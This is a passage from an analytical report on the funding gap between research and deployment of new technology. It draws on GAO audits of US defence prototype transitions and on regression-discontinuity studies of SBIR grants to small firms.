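The graph based on percentages is misleading. If universities specialise in basic research and companies in development, their lines will cross somewhere in between, whether or not any project lacks money. The two sectors' combined spending also rises from each stage to the next. But dollar totals can't show why companies turn inventions down. Industry would outspend universities whether every sound invention found a backer or none did.

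The finding that the lines never cross depends on the estimate of research behind inventions. Before adjusting for this research, universities spent more than twice as much as industry on basic research, and afterwards about half as much. Ferguson replies that the university figure would have to double to change the result. The figure could easily be that high, because he assumed one average grant for each invention. If a typical invention drew on two, the lines would cross. He also assumed that the research behind inventions had the same mix of stages as other university research, though it may well have been more applied.

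The comparison is also uneven because Ferguson narrowed the university side to inventions but kept all of industry's spending, most of which supports companies' own products. A university inventor can't use that money unless a company adopts the invention.

The NSF categories are also too broad to locate the valley, because a severe shortage at TRL 6 could go unnoticed in $160 billion of development spending. Ferguson accepts that his lines are only a general outline and recommends research on how spending is distributed within each stage. He suggests that companies adopt an invention when its risk-adjusted expected return passes a threshold, but he had no data on the returns of individual inventions. His thesis weakens a common argument for a funding gap, but it does not show that companies were right to refuse the inventions they turned down.

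### The Pentagon's prototype budget

The US Department of Defense has a separate budget category for prototypes, which makes funding for the middle stage easier to identify. For fiscal year 2026, the department requested nearly $180 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation. This included more than $20 billion for science and technology, which runs from basic research to early technology demonstrations, and about twice as much, more than $40 billion, for advanced component development and prototypes.

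A department that budgets more for prototypes than for research can still have a funding gap if prototypes cost much more than research projects. As a hypothetical example, suppose it spends $20 billion on 10,000 research projects at $2 million each and has $40 billion for prototypes at $50 million each. If one project in five deserves a prototype, the department needs $100 billion and can fund only 800 of the 2,000 worthwhile prototypes. If one project in fifty deserves a prototype, it needs $10 billion and has $30 billion left over. The same two budgets can therefore leave a severe shortage or a large surplus, depending on the share of projects that deserve a prototype.

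Much of the prototype money may also be tied to existing programmes. A missile programme with a prototype budget might have chosen its main components years ago. A laboratory with a promising new sensor can't use that budget, however large, unless the programme's managers want the sensor and can fit it into their schedule. The department's totals don't show how much money is open to technologies from outside existing programmes.

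### What companies say they lack

Firms' own accounts are more direct evidence of where they have trouble raising money. Branscomb and Auerswald report that entrepreneurs consistently find it hard to raise between $200,000 and $2 million. Jeff Sohl, who studies angel investors, estimated that angels put $10 billion to $20 billion a year into more than 30,000 ventures. The average is about $330,000 to $660,000 per venture, well within the range that entrepreneurs found difficult. Investors were therefore making deals of this size, but there may have been too few such deals, or founders may have struggled to find the right investor.

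The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Late-stage development and demonstrators* (about 2018) draws on interviews with people who make research decisions in engineering companies. Almost a third of the companies called support for late-stage development a considerable barrier to their research investment in the UK. The head of one small company said late-stage work had been harder to fund than early research.

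The Academy also notes that only 10% of the projects active in 2017 at Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, were larger than £1 million, which it takes as a sign that large, late-stage projects are relatively rare. But the number of projects is a poor guide to where the money goes, because ten projects of £3 million each would cost more than ninety of £200,000 each.

These interviews only partly support the funding account. Fewer than a third of the companies described a lack of late-stage support as a considerable barrier, and those that did had an interest in asking for more. The Academy's late stage also begins after the first prototype and includes full-scale demonstrations for customers, so it overlaps with the later gap between prototype and purchase. Large companies often responded to the lack of support by moving late-stage work abroad, which is a loss to Britain but may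 not stop the technology from reaching use.

Some of the obstacles the Royal Academy of Engineering describes were not shortages of money. Demand for British vehicle test sites exceeded their capacity, so some companies delayed their work, moved it abroad or paid for large projects themselves. Vodafone could test its 5G network across Milan only after the Italian government made radio frequencies available. CCm Technologies, which makes fertiliser from captured carbon dioxide, won a public grant that paid for engineering to build a full-size production unit. The company also found it much easier to engage customers once they could see the process working at full scale.

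Federal funding can also help a project win support inside a large company. At one of Branscomb and Auerswald's workshops, a participant from General Electric described a project to use amorphous silicon in medical imaging. The head of the medical business wanted to stop it, so the participant and his boss appealed to Jack Welch, the chief executive. The participant thought the appeal would have failed without their federal contracts, which showed Welch that outsiders would fund the work. General Electric could have paid for the project itself, so the contracts probably mattered more as an endorsement than as a source of funds.

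### Projects missing from the totals

Spending totals include only funded projects. Two countries could each spend $10 billion on prototypes while one funded nearly every sound proposal and the other only one in ten. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a list of refused proposals, with each one's stage, expected cost, reason for refusal and later history. Some of the refused projects will have found money elsewhere, and others will have failed a later test.

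Even a complete list of refusals would miss developers who never applied, and the U.S. Small Business Administration's survey of lenders suggests there can be many of them. These developers may have expected a refusal or had no use for a loan.

Funders can collect some of the missing evidence themselves. The Advanced Technology Program, the federal grant scheme that paid for Branscomb and Auerswald's work, surveyed its applicants to learn what happened to projects it had not funded. Such a survey can show whether a rejected project went ahead anyway, went ahead on a smaller scale, or stopped, but not whether a stopped project would have worked.

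## Audits of handoffs in the United States Department of Defense

Auditors of the US Department of Defense have followed individual prototypes after their development money ended, collecting some of the evidence that spending totals leave out. Most of this work comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The department is a good place to look for handoff problems because laboratories and research agencies pay for development, while separate acquisition offices, most of them in the Army, Navy and Air Force, buy and maintain equipment. A technology that the forces will use in quantity usually has to pass from a laboratory or research agency to a programme of record, which is an acquisition programme with its own approved line in the budget.

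### The wait for a budget

Even a prototype that a buyer wants can wait a long time for money. According to GAO's February 2026 audit, *Defense Research and Engineering*, almost two years can pass between proposing a project for the budget and receiving funds. Leaders first set priorities for the whole department. Each organisation then lists the projects it wants and their expected costs, senior officials review the lists, the department turns them into a budget request, and Congress appropriates the money. A team that finishes its tests just after the lists go in may have to wait for the next annual round before the two years start.

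The rules on what each kind of money can buy make the wait harder to shorten. Thomas (2023), an engineer at a Navy aircraft centre, explains in *Understanding the Valleys of Death* that research and procurement have separate appropriations, and that officials may not spend one on the other's purposes. Research money is divided into eight categories, several of which roughly follow the TRLs. For example, basic research funds suit a technology at level 1 or 2, and system development funds suit one at levels 6 to 9. If a technology matures faster than expected, its developers may hold the wrong category of money for the next step, and moving funds from elsewhere can require congressional approval. Research money also shrinks once a weapon is in production, even though a new component could still improve the weapon.

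Thomas partly defends the process, arguing that if officials could move money easily, the review of competing needs would gradually lose its meaning. GAO adds that the process gives Congress the information it needs for oversight. But a fixed delay holds up good projects as much as bad ones. A large contractor can give its engineers other work for two years, while a small company has to keep paying them without a contract, so the wait may favour large firms more than firms with good technology.

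### The Joint Fires Network

The Joint Fires Network gives commanders in different services a shared picture of targets so they can plan and carry out strikes together. US Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces in that region, worked on the prototype with the Pentagon's research office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Regional commands mostly rely on the military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) to buy the equipment they use.

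Officials told GAO it was unclear which military department would lead development of the prototype, and that the departments had not invested enough in it. The research office had to lead the work itself. Its officials said the process would have gone more smoothly if they had had authority to direct the transition. By the time of the audit, the network was moving to a programme of record led by the Air Force.

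This is close to what the handoff account predicts. A user wanted the network and a development team existed, but the organisations with acquisition budgets each had other priorities. Money was also short, though the departments could have supplied it if one of them had taken responsibility. However, the story comes from officials who want more influence over the departments' budgets, and the audit gives no test results that would show whether a department had technical reasons to hold back. The same officials said that in several other cases a command had asked for a technology that was ready, but no military department had budgeted for it.

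GAO suggested that Congress let the research office certify the departments' research budgets. Each department would submit its proposed budget early, and the research office would report whether it was adequate. Officials at the research office say they now usually see only headline figures and have less than two weeks to review them. The Army, Navy and Air Force objected that certification would cause delays, add work and restrict their autonomy. Certification would also give the research office less power than the officials wanted in the Joint Fires case, because the office could point out that nobody had budgeted for a prototype but couldn't order a department to take one.

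### Why most prototypes in some programmes transition

The research office runs three prototype programmes, which received $427.5 million in fiscal year 2023 and $361.4 million in 2024. It reported these results to GAO:

| Programme | Projects that transitioned, fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Acceleration | 13 of 15 (87%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Rapid Prototyping Program | 10 of 12 (83%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
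| Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve | 19 of 23 (83%) | No results yet |
| Total | 42 of 50 (84%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |

These rates do not rule out a valley of death, because they cover only projects that had already found support. In Defense Innovation Acceleration, the military departments typically pay at least half the cost of a project. A department that has spent millions of dollars on a prototype probably has a use for it and an office ready to receive it. Suppose that laboratories produce 200 working demonstrations, that military departments agree to share the cost of 20 prototypes, and that 17 of those transition. The programme would correctly report a rate of 85%, but that rate would not show that 183 of the 200 demonstrations never reached a programme of record, or how many of those 183 deserved to.

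The research office counts a transition as successful when a prototype capability transfers to a military department's programme of record. That programme may still have to finish the design, test it and buy it, so a transition can happen years before anyone uses the technology in the field. *Defense Acquisition Reform*, GAO director Oakley's June 2025 testimony to Congress, put the average time from the start of a major acquisition programme to its first usable capability at almost 12 years. Many prototypes join a programme already under way and should wait less. Even so, the programme could be cancelled or drop the component after the research office has counted the transition.

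In a 2013 audit, GAO found that the department's transition programmes reported an average historical transition rate of over 70%, and that most of them chose fairly mature technologies. Results were weaker in an earlier GAO review that used a stricter measure, whether users had full capability. It examined three new transition programmes that funded 68 projects in fiscal years 2003 and 2004. They had completed 11 projects by the time of the review, and only 4 of those were giving users full capability. The programmes were too new to judge fairly, but the figures show that a project can be completed well before its technology is in full use.

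### Agreements and projects at the Defense Innovation Unit

The department created the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. The unit publishes a description of a military problem, and companies reply with a short paper or a set of slides. It then negotiates agreements for prototypes, which companies are supposed to complete in 12 to 24 months. If a prototype succeeds and the company won the original agreement in a competition, the department can award a production contract without a second competition. This removes one possible obstacle at the handoff, but production still needs funding.

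GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) reports that the unit awarded 450 prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, and that 62 of them led to production awards. The unit also reported that 51% of its work moved from prototype to production. The audit's summary describes this rate as a share of completed prototypes, but the body describes it as a share of projects with at least one completed prototype agreement.

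The two descriptions can give very different results, because one project may involve several companies. A project to track cyber threats produced four prototypes, three of which had moved to production by September 2024. Another project, for a small underwater vehicle, produced two prototypes, one of which moved to production. The success rate is 67% by prototype (four of six) but 100% by project, because each project had at least one prototype move to production. GAO did not choose its examples to be representative.

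If the summary's description is right, the unit had completed about 122 prototypes, since 62 is 51% of 122. If the body's description is right, readers can't work out the number of projects from the 62 agreements, because several may belong to the same project.

The 14% found by dividing 62 by 450 isn't a success rate either, because the 450 include agreements that companies were still working on. For example, the unit had awarded nine agreements by September 2023 for a project to link military and commercial communications networks, and expected the companies to finish a year later. Some agreements also pay for alternatives. If two companies build prototypes for the same need and the military buys the better one, the project has succeeded even though only half its agreements reached production. A fairer measure would be the share of projects begun in one year that had reached production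 after, say, five years.

The underwater vehicle shows why the length of that period matters. The Navy wanted to replace a small vehicle that finds and identifies objects on the ocean floor. Two companies successfully completed prototypes in 2019, and one of them received a Navy production contract in 2023. The other prototype is still available for the Navy to buy. A study in 2022 would have counted the project as stopped, while one in 2024 would have counted it as a success.

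The audit does not explain the four-year wait. The winning prototype worked and the Navy already used a vehicle of this kind, so technical failure and lack of need are poor explanations. Another of the unit's projects, a set of tools that use public data to help troops find targets, moved faster. The military partner had planned for production money in future budgets before the unit took on the project. The company finished the prototype in 2023, and the unit reported a production agreement in November 2024. The contrast suggests that early budgeting helps, although the projects differed in many other ways.

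Military and other government partners provided more than 90% of the roughly $1.7 billion committed to the unit's prototypes, so here too most projects began with a paying user. Officials said that even when a prototype worked, the programme office could still have trouble securing long-term funding. They considered a transition rate of about 50% to reflect a reasonable level of risk. The production awards have a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, but the department could spend much less.

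In 2023 the unit concluded that its work had had a limited effect, partly because the department struggles to buy new technology in large quantities. It decided to concentrate on the most urgent military problems and placed more staff with the commands and services that would use the results. Its funding rose from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in 2024, of which $589 million was to help put technologies into the field. GAO found that the unit had not consistently set a target for transitions and that, by September 2024, it had no measurable goals for the new strategy.

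### Why completed projects stopped

The most useful evidence on the three accounts comes from an older scheme, the Rapid Innovation Program. Congress ordered its creation in the defence act for fiscal 2011 to get new technologies, mainly from small businesses, into acquisition programmes. Projects could normally receive up to $3 million and last up to two years. For GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015), auditors traced all 52 projects due to finish by July 2014. Companies had completed 44 of them, with these outcomes:

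| Outcome | Completed projects |
|---|---|
| Moved to an acquisition programme, a military user or a main contractor, or became a commercial product | 22 |
| Worked as planned, but no user had committed to it | 12 |
| Needed more development or testing | 4 |
| Failed to meet requirements, or was no better than existing technology | 6 |

The six projects in the last row fit the selection account. An antenna meant to work despite enemy jamming missed a performance standard, and a flare offered no significant improvement over the one the Air Force already used. The other four needed more work. One of them, a torpedo nose assembly, still had to pass further tests. It could have provided a cheaper second source for the part, so more money for testing might have been enough to restart the project.

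Every project in the review had named an acquisition programme or potential user at the start, but 12 had no committed user. Officials gave several reasons for such outcomes, not all of which were failures of the handoff. The Navy had an interested partner for a device that filters interference out of military radios, but could not get money for it into the 2015 or 2016 budget and was trying again for 2017. Other technologies worked but lost their purpose as missions in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down, which supports the selection account. The Army had built a prototype field kitchen mainly to learn what to ask for in a programme planned for 2019, so the lack of an immediate transition did not mean the project had failed.

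More than half of the 22 projects that did not transition had therefore worked as planned. This counts against the idea that projects stop mainly because they perform badly, but only for technologies that had already passed a highly competitive selection. The department received more than 11,000 short proposals between 2011 and 2015 and expected to fund about 435. Poor technologies may have been much more common among the proposals that were not selected.

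Transition rates also varied between the services. The Navy and Air Force had largely asked their acquisition offices which technologies they needed, and 15 of their 25 completed projects transitioned. The Army had relied mainly on its research community to choose topics, and only 3 of its 10 projects transitioned. GAO saw this as a sign that mature technology and early commitment from users improve the odds. However, of the seven Army projects that did not transition, only two had worked but lacked a user. The other five had failed, lost out to existing technology or needed more work. Researchers who don't consult users may well build things that miss the users' requirements, so a handoff problem could look like a technical one. With only ten Army projects, the difference could also be due to chance.

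### How the definition changes the rate

GAO complained in 2015 that the department did not follow Rapid Innovation projects after completion. Five years later, a larger survey partly filled the gap. For DoD's *Defense Rapid Innovation Fund, Assessment of Program Effectiveness* (2020), researchers at TechLink, a technology transfer centre at Montana State University, asked companies what had happened to 670 awards from the 2011 to 2016 competitions. They obtained answers for 96% of the awards. The share that succeeded depends on which answer counts:

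| Definition of success | Awards | Share of all 670 |
|---|---|---|
| The military uses the technology, or the company expects it to soon | 379 | 57% |
| The military uses the technology | 208 | 31% |
| The company has sold a resulting product or service to the military | 178 | 27% |
| The technology is in a programme of record | 108 | 16% |

DoD listed the 57% among its headline results and said that at least that share of projects should lead directly to military use. But 171 of the 379 awards counted only because companies expected the military to use the technology soon. Companies have an incentive to be optimistic, and some may know little about their military customers' plans. Such awards made up a smaller share of the older competitions. Some of those earlier expectations will have come true and others will have faded, but a single survey can't show how many of each. The 31%, however,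 may understate the eventual rate, because companies had finished some of the newest projects only a few months before the survey.

The programme of record is too narrow a test for some purposes, because a device that troops use every day has crossed the valley of death whether or not it has its own budget line. Of the 208 technologies in use, 85 had reached military units as prototypes or operational systems that could work in the field. Sales are too broad a test. Companies reported $2.4 billion in military sales, compared with about $1.4 billion in awards, but $253 million of those sales came from technologies that the military did not yet use, mostly through orders for testing.

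The Rapid Innovation awards had a transition rate of 16% by the programme-of-record test, compared with 84% for the research office's prototype programmes in fiscal 2023. These rates are a poor measure of relative quality because the newer programmes may have started with more committed partners, and officials rather than companies reported their outcomes. None of these figures shows what would have happened without the programme, a question economists have studied for Air Force grants to small firms.

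In another audit, GAO (2015) could not give a reliable transition rate for 150 completed programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, because DARPA defined and assessed transitions inconsistently. In August 2022, three under secretaries of defence agreed that a transition could also mean putting a new capability into the field, or passing a technology to industry or another government agency. Under that definition, a laboratory invention that a private company takes up counts as a transition, even if the military never buys it. The research office still defined transition as transfer to a programme of record in the 2023 and 2024 figures it gave GAO.

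The department set up a group in February 2024 to track transitions, and the group was still working on this in August 2025. The data are hard to collect. One research office official estimated that its requests for information captured only 70% to 80% of the technology projects under way in the military departments. If managers are slower to report stalled projects, the overall transition rate will look better than it is.

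### Programmes for different parts of the gap

The Rapid Innovation Program received no money for fiscal 2020, but the department has since added other programs. Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), which began in fiscal 2022, pays for the first production of technologies whose development is complete. It is open to small businesses and to other companies with no more than $500 million in defence contracts. For example, it has helped small companies increase deliveries of mine-detection sensors for uncrewed vessels. APFIT addresses the two-year delay by letting a company start production while its customer waits for the regular budget, but it comes too late for a laboratory demonstration that still needs a prototype. GAO's 2026 audit gives no figures on how many of the technologies it funds later win regular orders.

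The Air Force's Strategic Funding Increase awards, known as STRATFI, support small companies at an earlier point. The Air Force adds small-business research money to matching funds from a government customer, private investors or both. The match is useful evidence that someone besides the inventor wants the technology, but requiring a match excludes companies that have a sound prototype and no customer or investor. Those companies are the main focus of the funding and handoff accounts. A high success rate among the winners would therefore be hard to interpret, as it is for Defense Innovation Acceleration.

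The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, created in 2021, funded prototypes to meet needs that several services shared, and tested them in repeated exercises with troops. The military departments submitted most of the proposals and managed the work, but the research office chose which to fund. Navy officials complained that some of its choices did not match Navy priorities. Army officials said they had at first thought the money would be added to their research budget as "free money". In fiscal 2024 the research office made clear that it would offset the money with cuts elsewhere in the departments' research budgets.

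When the money was extra, a department gave up little by accepting a joint project. Once the offsets meant that each project displaced something else in its own research budget, a department had reason to refuse any project it would not have chosen itself. But a programme that funded only what individual departments wanted could do little for shared needs like the Joint Fires Network.

In June 2025 the department proposed cancelling the reserve, despite its reported transition rate of 83% in fiscal 2023. The department would still pay for existing projects to finish. An official told GAO that the reserve was no longer a priority for senior leaders, and the audit does not establish that the disputes caused the decision.

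Oakley described the Defense Innovation Unit and the department's financial flexibilities as largely "workarounds" for problems in the acquisition system. They can help individual technologies, but their projects eventually need regular funding, which comes through the same budget process that other projects depend on.

### Reforms since late 2025

In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began reforming acquisition across the department, according to *GAO*, a February 2026 news report in Air & Space Forces Magazine. That same month, the research office cut its list of top technology priorities to six. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the office's head, Emil Michael, sole authority to coordinate the department's innovation organisations, including the Defense Innovation Unit. Hegseth also told the services to submit plans that spring for organising their laboratories around commercial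 technology, technology that only the military needs, and new ways of operating.

These changes partly reverse an earlier reform. Until 2018 a single under secretary oversaw both research and acquisition. Congress split the job because it wanted the research side to take more risks and be free to fail. Michael's new authority brings more of the innovation organisations together, but the military departments still draw up their own budgets, and only Congress can grant the certification power that GAO proposed.

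The reforms are too recent for transition rates to show whether they work. A new project that a service proposed in response to the January memo might not receive money until late 2027. A rise in the rate before then would probably reflect projects that officials chose under the old system, or another change in the definition of a transition.

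## Natural experiments on research grants to small firms

Research grants to small firms offer the best evidence on what would have happened without the programme, which the Pentagon's transition rates don't show. Some agencies rank applicants and fund projects from the top of the list down, so the last winner and the first loser are often very similar.

### The Small Business Innovation Research programme

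Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982 to strengthen high-technology industry and support small firms. According to *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, an evaluation by Howell (2019), an economist at New York University, eleven federal agencies must spend 3.2% of their budgets for outside research on the programme. Applicants must be based in the United States, have fewer than 500 employees and be at least 51% American-owned. The government takes no share in the firm and requires no matching money. Applying can occupy one or two employees full time for two months.

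Phase 1 pays for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. The Department of Energy's limit for these grants rose in steps from $50,000 in 1983 to $150,000 in 2013 and $200,000 in 2019. Winners can then apply for Phase 2, which pays about $1 million over two years for larger or later-stage demonstrations. Phase 3 is commercialisation, for which firms normally have to find other money. On the TRL scale, Phase 1 ends at roughly level 3 or 4, and Phase 2 covers the start of the valley.

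Congress authorises SBIR for a few years at a time. The extension it passed in 2022 expired on 30 September 2025, and agencies needed new legislation to make further awards after that date. All the evidence below comes from awards made before then.

### How regression discontinuity works

Regression discontinuity treats the cut-off for an award as close to a lottery. Suppose five firms enter each of many competitions, officials give grants to the top two, and a grant raises any firm's chance of attracting venture capital by 8 percentage points.

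| Rank | Chance without a grant | Grant? | Chance that researchers observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 38% |
| 2 | 14% | Yes | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | No | 12% |
| 4 | 6% | No | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | No | 3% |

The winners average 30% and the losers 7%. This 23-point gap is much larger than the grant's true effect of 8 points, because the officials chose firms that were already stronger. The second and third firms differ by 10 points, which is much closer to the true effect. Researchers can remove some of the remaining error by estimating how outcomes change with rank and subtracting the expected difference between neighbouring firms.

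The method fails if somebody can move a favoured applicant above the cut-off. At the Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants in each competition using reviews by outside experts, and a separate office decides how many to fund. The officials don't know the cut-off when they rank the applicants. Competitions are small, with about ten applicants and one or two awards, so firms ranked next to each other could still differ in quality. In the online appendix to *Financing Innovation*, Howell compared the characteristics that firms just above and just below the cut-off had before the award. About 9.1% of the narrow winners and 8.4% of the narrow losers had already received venture capital, and their average ages were 9.4 and 10.4 years. Neither difference was statistically significant.

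### The first grant at the Department of Energy

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, applied this design to the department's offices for fossil energy and for energy efficiency and renewables. Her rankings, from 1995 to 2013, cover 5,021 applications from firms that had not already won a grant from these offices. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), estimated that a Phase 1 grant raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%.

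The grant almost certainly helped, but how much is less certain. When Howell compared only the firms immediately on either side of the cutoff, she found an effect of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 3.4, giving a 95% range of about 3 to 17 points. When she included firms of every rank and adjusted for rank, she found an effect of 6.1 points, with a range of about 1 to 12.

Young firms gained the most. In the 2014 draft, Howell found an effect of 16.8 points for firms less than three years old and 4.7 points for firms aged ten or more. For solar companies, the chance of getting venture capital rose from about 11% to 35%. This pattern fits the funding account, because investors know least about young firms and new technologies. However, splitting the sample this finely makes each estimate less reliable.

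Using census records for about 2,100 of the applicants, Howell also estimated that a Phase 1 grant left a firm with about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than it would otherwise have had. The draft reported that the share of firms that had ever sold a product rose from 52% to 63%. This is weaker evidence, because contractors searched the web for signs of sales and did not record whether the sales came before or after the grant.

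The patent results vary more with the method. In one statistical model in the 2019 report, winners had about two and a half times as many patents as losers, after weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. (The summary calls this an increase of about 250%, but it is an increase of about 150%.) A different model gave an increase of about 30%. In the 2014 draft, Howell measured citations differently and found no effect on them.

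An effect on winners doesn't prove that the programme increased total investment, because investors might have moved money from losers to winners. Venture capitalists tend to invest near their offices, so Howell checked whether the effect was larger when the competing firms were in the same metropolitan area. The effect was 11.9 points there and 9.9 points elsewhere, not a significant difference. She could not test whether winners drew investment away from firms that never applied.

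### Money or endorsement

Howell argued that the grants attracted investors by paying for useful work, not by signaling expert approval. After controlling for who won, she found that the department's rankings did not predict which firms would attract venture capital. An award therefore gave investors little information about a firm's quality. Almost all of the roughly thirty venture capitalists she interviewed also said the awards did not certify quality.

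Her example is Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes equipment that generates electricity from ocean waves. In May 2011 it won a Phase 1 grant for engineering, modelling and prototype tests of its generator and mooring lines. Six months later it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, which its chief executive credited to the proof-of-concept work. Three years after that, the company was still testing the technology in the ocean.

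The statistical argument is incomplete because investors never see the rankings and might wrongly treat an award as a sign of quality, which Howell accepts she can't rule out. More direct evidence comes from Europe, where some firms received an official mark of quality without any money. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024), in *The causal effects of R&D grants*, found that the mark alone did not improve firms' performance, while grants had sizeable effects on a wide range of outcomes.

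These findings support the funding explanation for the step from laboratory idea to proof of concept. With a grant that was small by the standards of energy technology, some firms that had little to show investors were able to produce a test result. But this step comes before the valley, which begins roughly where Phase 1 ends.

### The second grant

Phase 2 is the more relevant test, and its results are much weaker. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an article for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell writes that the larger grant had "no measurable effect", apart from a small increase in citation-weighted patents. The 2019 report also finds no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages.

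Phase 2 grants had a sizable effect on patents, though a small one for the money spent. Howell estimated that a Phase 2 grant doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents. When she estimated the effects of both phases together, the increase was about 40%. The effect shrank and lost statistical significance when she included firms that had won before.

The Phase 2 estimates are also less secure than those for Phase 1. Many competitions had two or fewer Phase 2 applicants, so in the 2019 report Howell compared winners with losers without using rankings. If officials had picked the stronger firms, the grant would have looked more effective than it was, so such selection is a poor explanation for finding no effect. The small sample is a better explanation, since the main analysis had only 408 applications. Howell did use Phase 2 rankings in the 2014 draft. When both phases were analysed together,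 the estimated effects on venture capital ranged from about zero to minus 4 points, but the margin of error allowed an increase of up to 12 points.

An increase of 12 points would be larger than the main estimate for Phase 1, which was about 9 points, but a Phase 2 grant was $1 million and a Phase 1 grant was $150,000. Per dollar, the Phase 1 grant would still have had about five times the effect.

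In 2012 the department spent $112 million on 111 Phase 2 grants and $38 million on 257 Phase 1 grants. Howell calculates that the Phase 2 money would have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 grants. She does not recommend moving all of it, partly because some firms apply for Phase 1 hoping to win Phase 2. The change could also make the valley of death worse, as the Phoenix Center's model defines it, because the department would fund many more proofs of concept and none of the demonstrations that follow.

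### Why winners did not apply again

About 37% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2. Within two years of their first award, 19% of these firms had received venture capital, compared with 8% of those that applied.

One explanation is that the rules drove away the firms that could have benefited from the money. A firm could not apply if an outside investor owned more than half of it, and Howell says firms were also not supposed to change their business strategy. Under the second rule, a company that found a better use for its invention during Phase 1, as Fry did for Silver's glue, might have had to give up either the grant or the better idea.

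The ownership rule can explain only some of the missing applications. Out of every 100 Phase 1 winners, 37 did not apply for Phase 2, and only about 7 of those had venture capital within two years. Some of those 7 will have remained eligible because their investors bought less than half the firm.

Some firms with venture capital probably didn't apply for Phase 2 because they no longer needed the grant. Founders told Howell that the paperwork was so heavy that applying was sometimes not worthwhile once they had private money. Oscilla won a Phase 2 grant, but its chief executive said applying might not have been worthwhile if the company had raised $10 million from investors. For the firms that no longer needed the grant, a good test result had already brought in private money for the next stage. Other firms may have skipped Phase 2 because their Phase 1 work failed, as the selection account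 would predict. Howell's figures don't show how many firms had each reason.

The other explanation is that money for the middle stage does little, at least for the firms that apply for it. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, similarly found that winning an Air Force Phase 2 award, which provides $300,000 to $2 million for a prototype, had no effect on the outcomes they studied. They suggest that the prospect of a Phase 2 award may still encourage firms and investors to put more into a project after Phase 1. Comparing Phase 2 winners with losers would miss this effect.

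On balance, the second explanation has more support for the firms that applied, but nobody has tested it for the firms that left. The results are evidence against the simplest funding explanation, that money for the next stage would restart most stalled projects. Larger grants might still do so, because $1 million may be far too little to build and test an energy prototype in real conditions. The department could learn more by dropping the ownership and strategy rules in randomly chosen competitions and comparing who applies and what happens to them.

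### Open competitions at the Air Force

The Air Force study also tested whether it matters who decides what to build. In its traditional SBIR competitions, known as Conventional, the Air Force asked for something very specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added Open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need, and it kept running the Conventional ones.

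An Open Phase 1 award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for a Conventional one. Open winners had to write a report on whether their idea was feasible and find a partner in the Air Force who might want to buy their technology.

Howell and colleagues focused on 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined the cut-off score, so no single evaluator could easily move a firm across it. The table shows how winning changed a firm's chances of each outcome by January 2023.

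| Outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 points | Down 8.6 points, not significant |
| Venture capital | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | Down, weakly significant |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | Up 7 points | No effect |
| More than one further SBIR award | No effect | Up by about three times the average rate, weakly significant |

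These are large effects for $50,000, and the estimates are imprecise. The result for defence contracts has a p-value of 0.019, which implies a 95% range of very roughly 2 to 21 points. Howell and colleagues also describe the 12-point venture capital result inconsistently, as the effect of an Open award in their introduction but as the difference between the Open and Conventional effects in their results. The finding that Conventional awards failed looks more reliable, because it also appears in data from 2003 to 2016, before Open competitions existed.

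The first row measures military adoption by whether the firm later won a non-SBIR Defense Department contract from any of the services. Howell and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that SBIR technology has no other route into military use. But the later contract may be for a different technology, or may pay for more research. The measure is therefore closer to whether a firm found a customer than to whether it proved a prototype in operation.

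The paper's own examples show how hard it is to tell whether an award caused a firm's later success. Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, before a three-month study could have finished. Anduril's first federal contract was an Open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. But it already had venture backing and might have succeeded without the award. In the clearest example of one technology moving forward, Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a $149,000 Conventional award in 2016 to work on gimbals, which are pivoting supports, and a $7.5 million contract for its tactical gimbals in 2018. The case for Open awards therefore depends on the comparison of winners and losers.

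### Openness or different applicants

Almost 10% of applicants to Open competitions already had venture capital, compared with just over 2% in Conventional competitions. Howell and colleagues tried in three ways to separate the effect of openness from the effect of this difference in applicants, since an agency that can't change who applies would want to know whether openness itself helps.

Adjusting for each firm's age and size and for 25 technology categories barely changed the results. Splitting the sample by age showed that the gains in military contracts and in wide-ranging patents came from the older firms, so an influx of start-ups can't explain them.

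They then compared more and less open competitions within the Conventional programme. They used software to measure how similar the proposals in each competition were, assuming that a looser brief attracts more varied proposals. Winning in the looser competitions led to more and better-cited patents than winning in the narrow ones. The evidence of a difference was weaker for military contracts, and there was no significant difference for venture capital.

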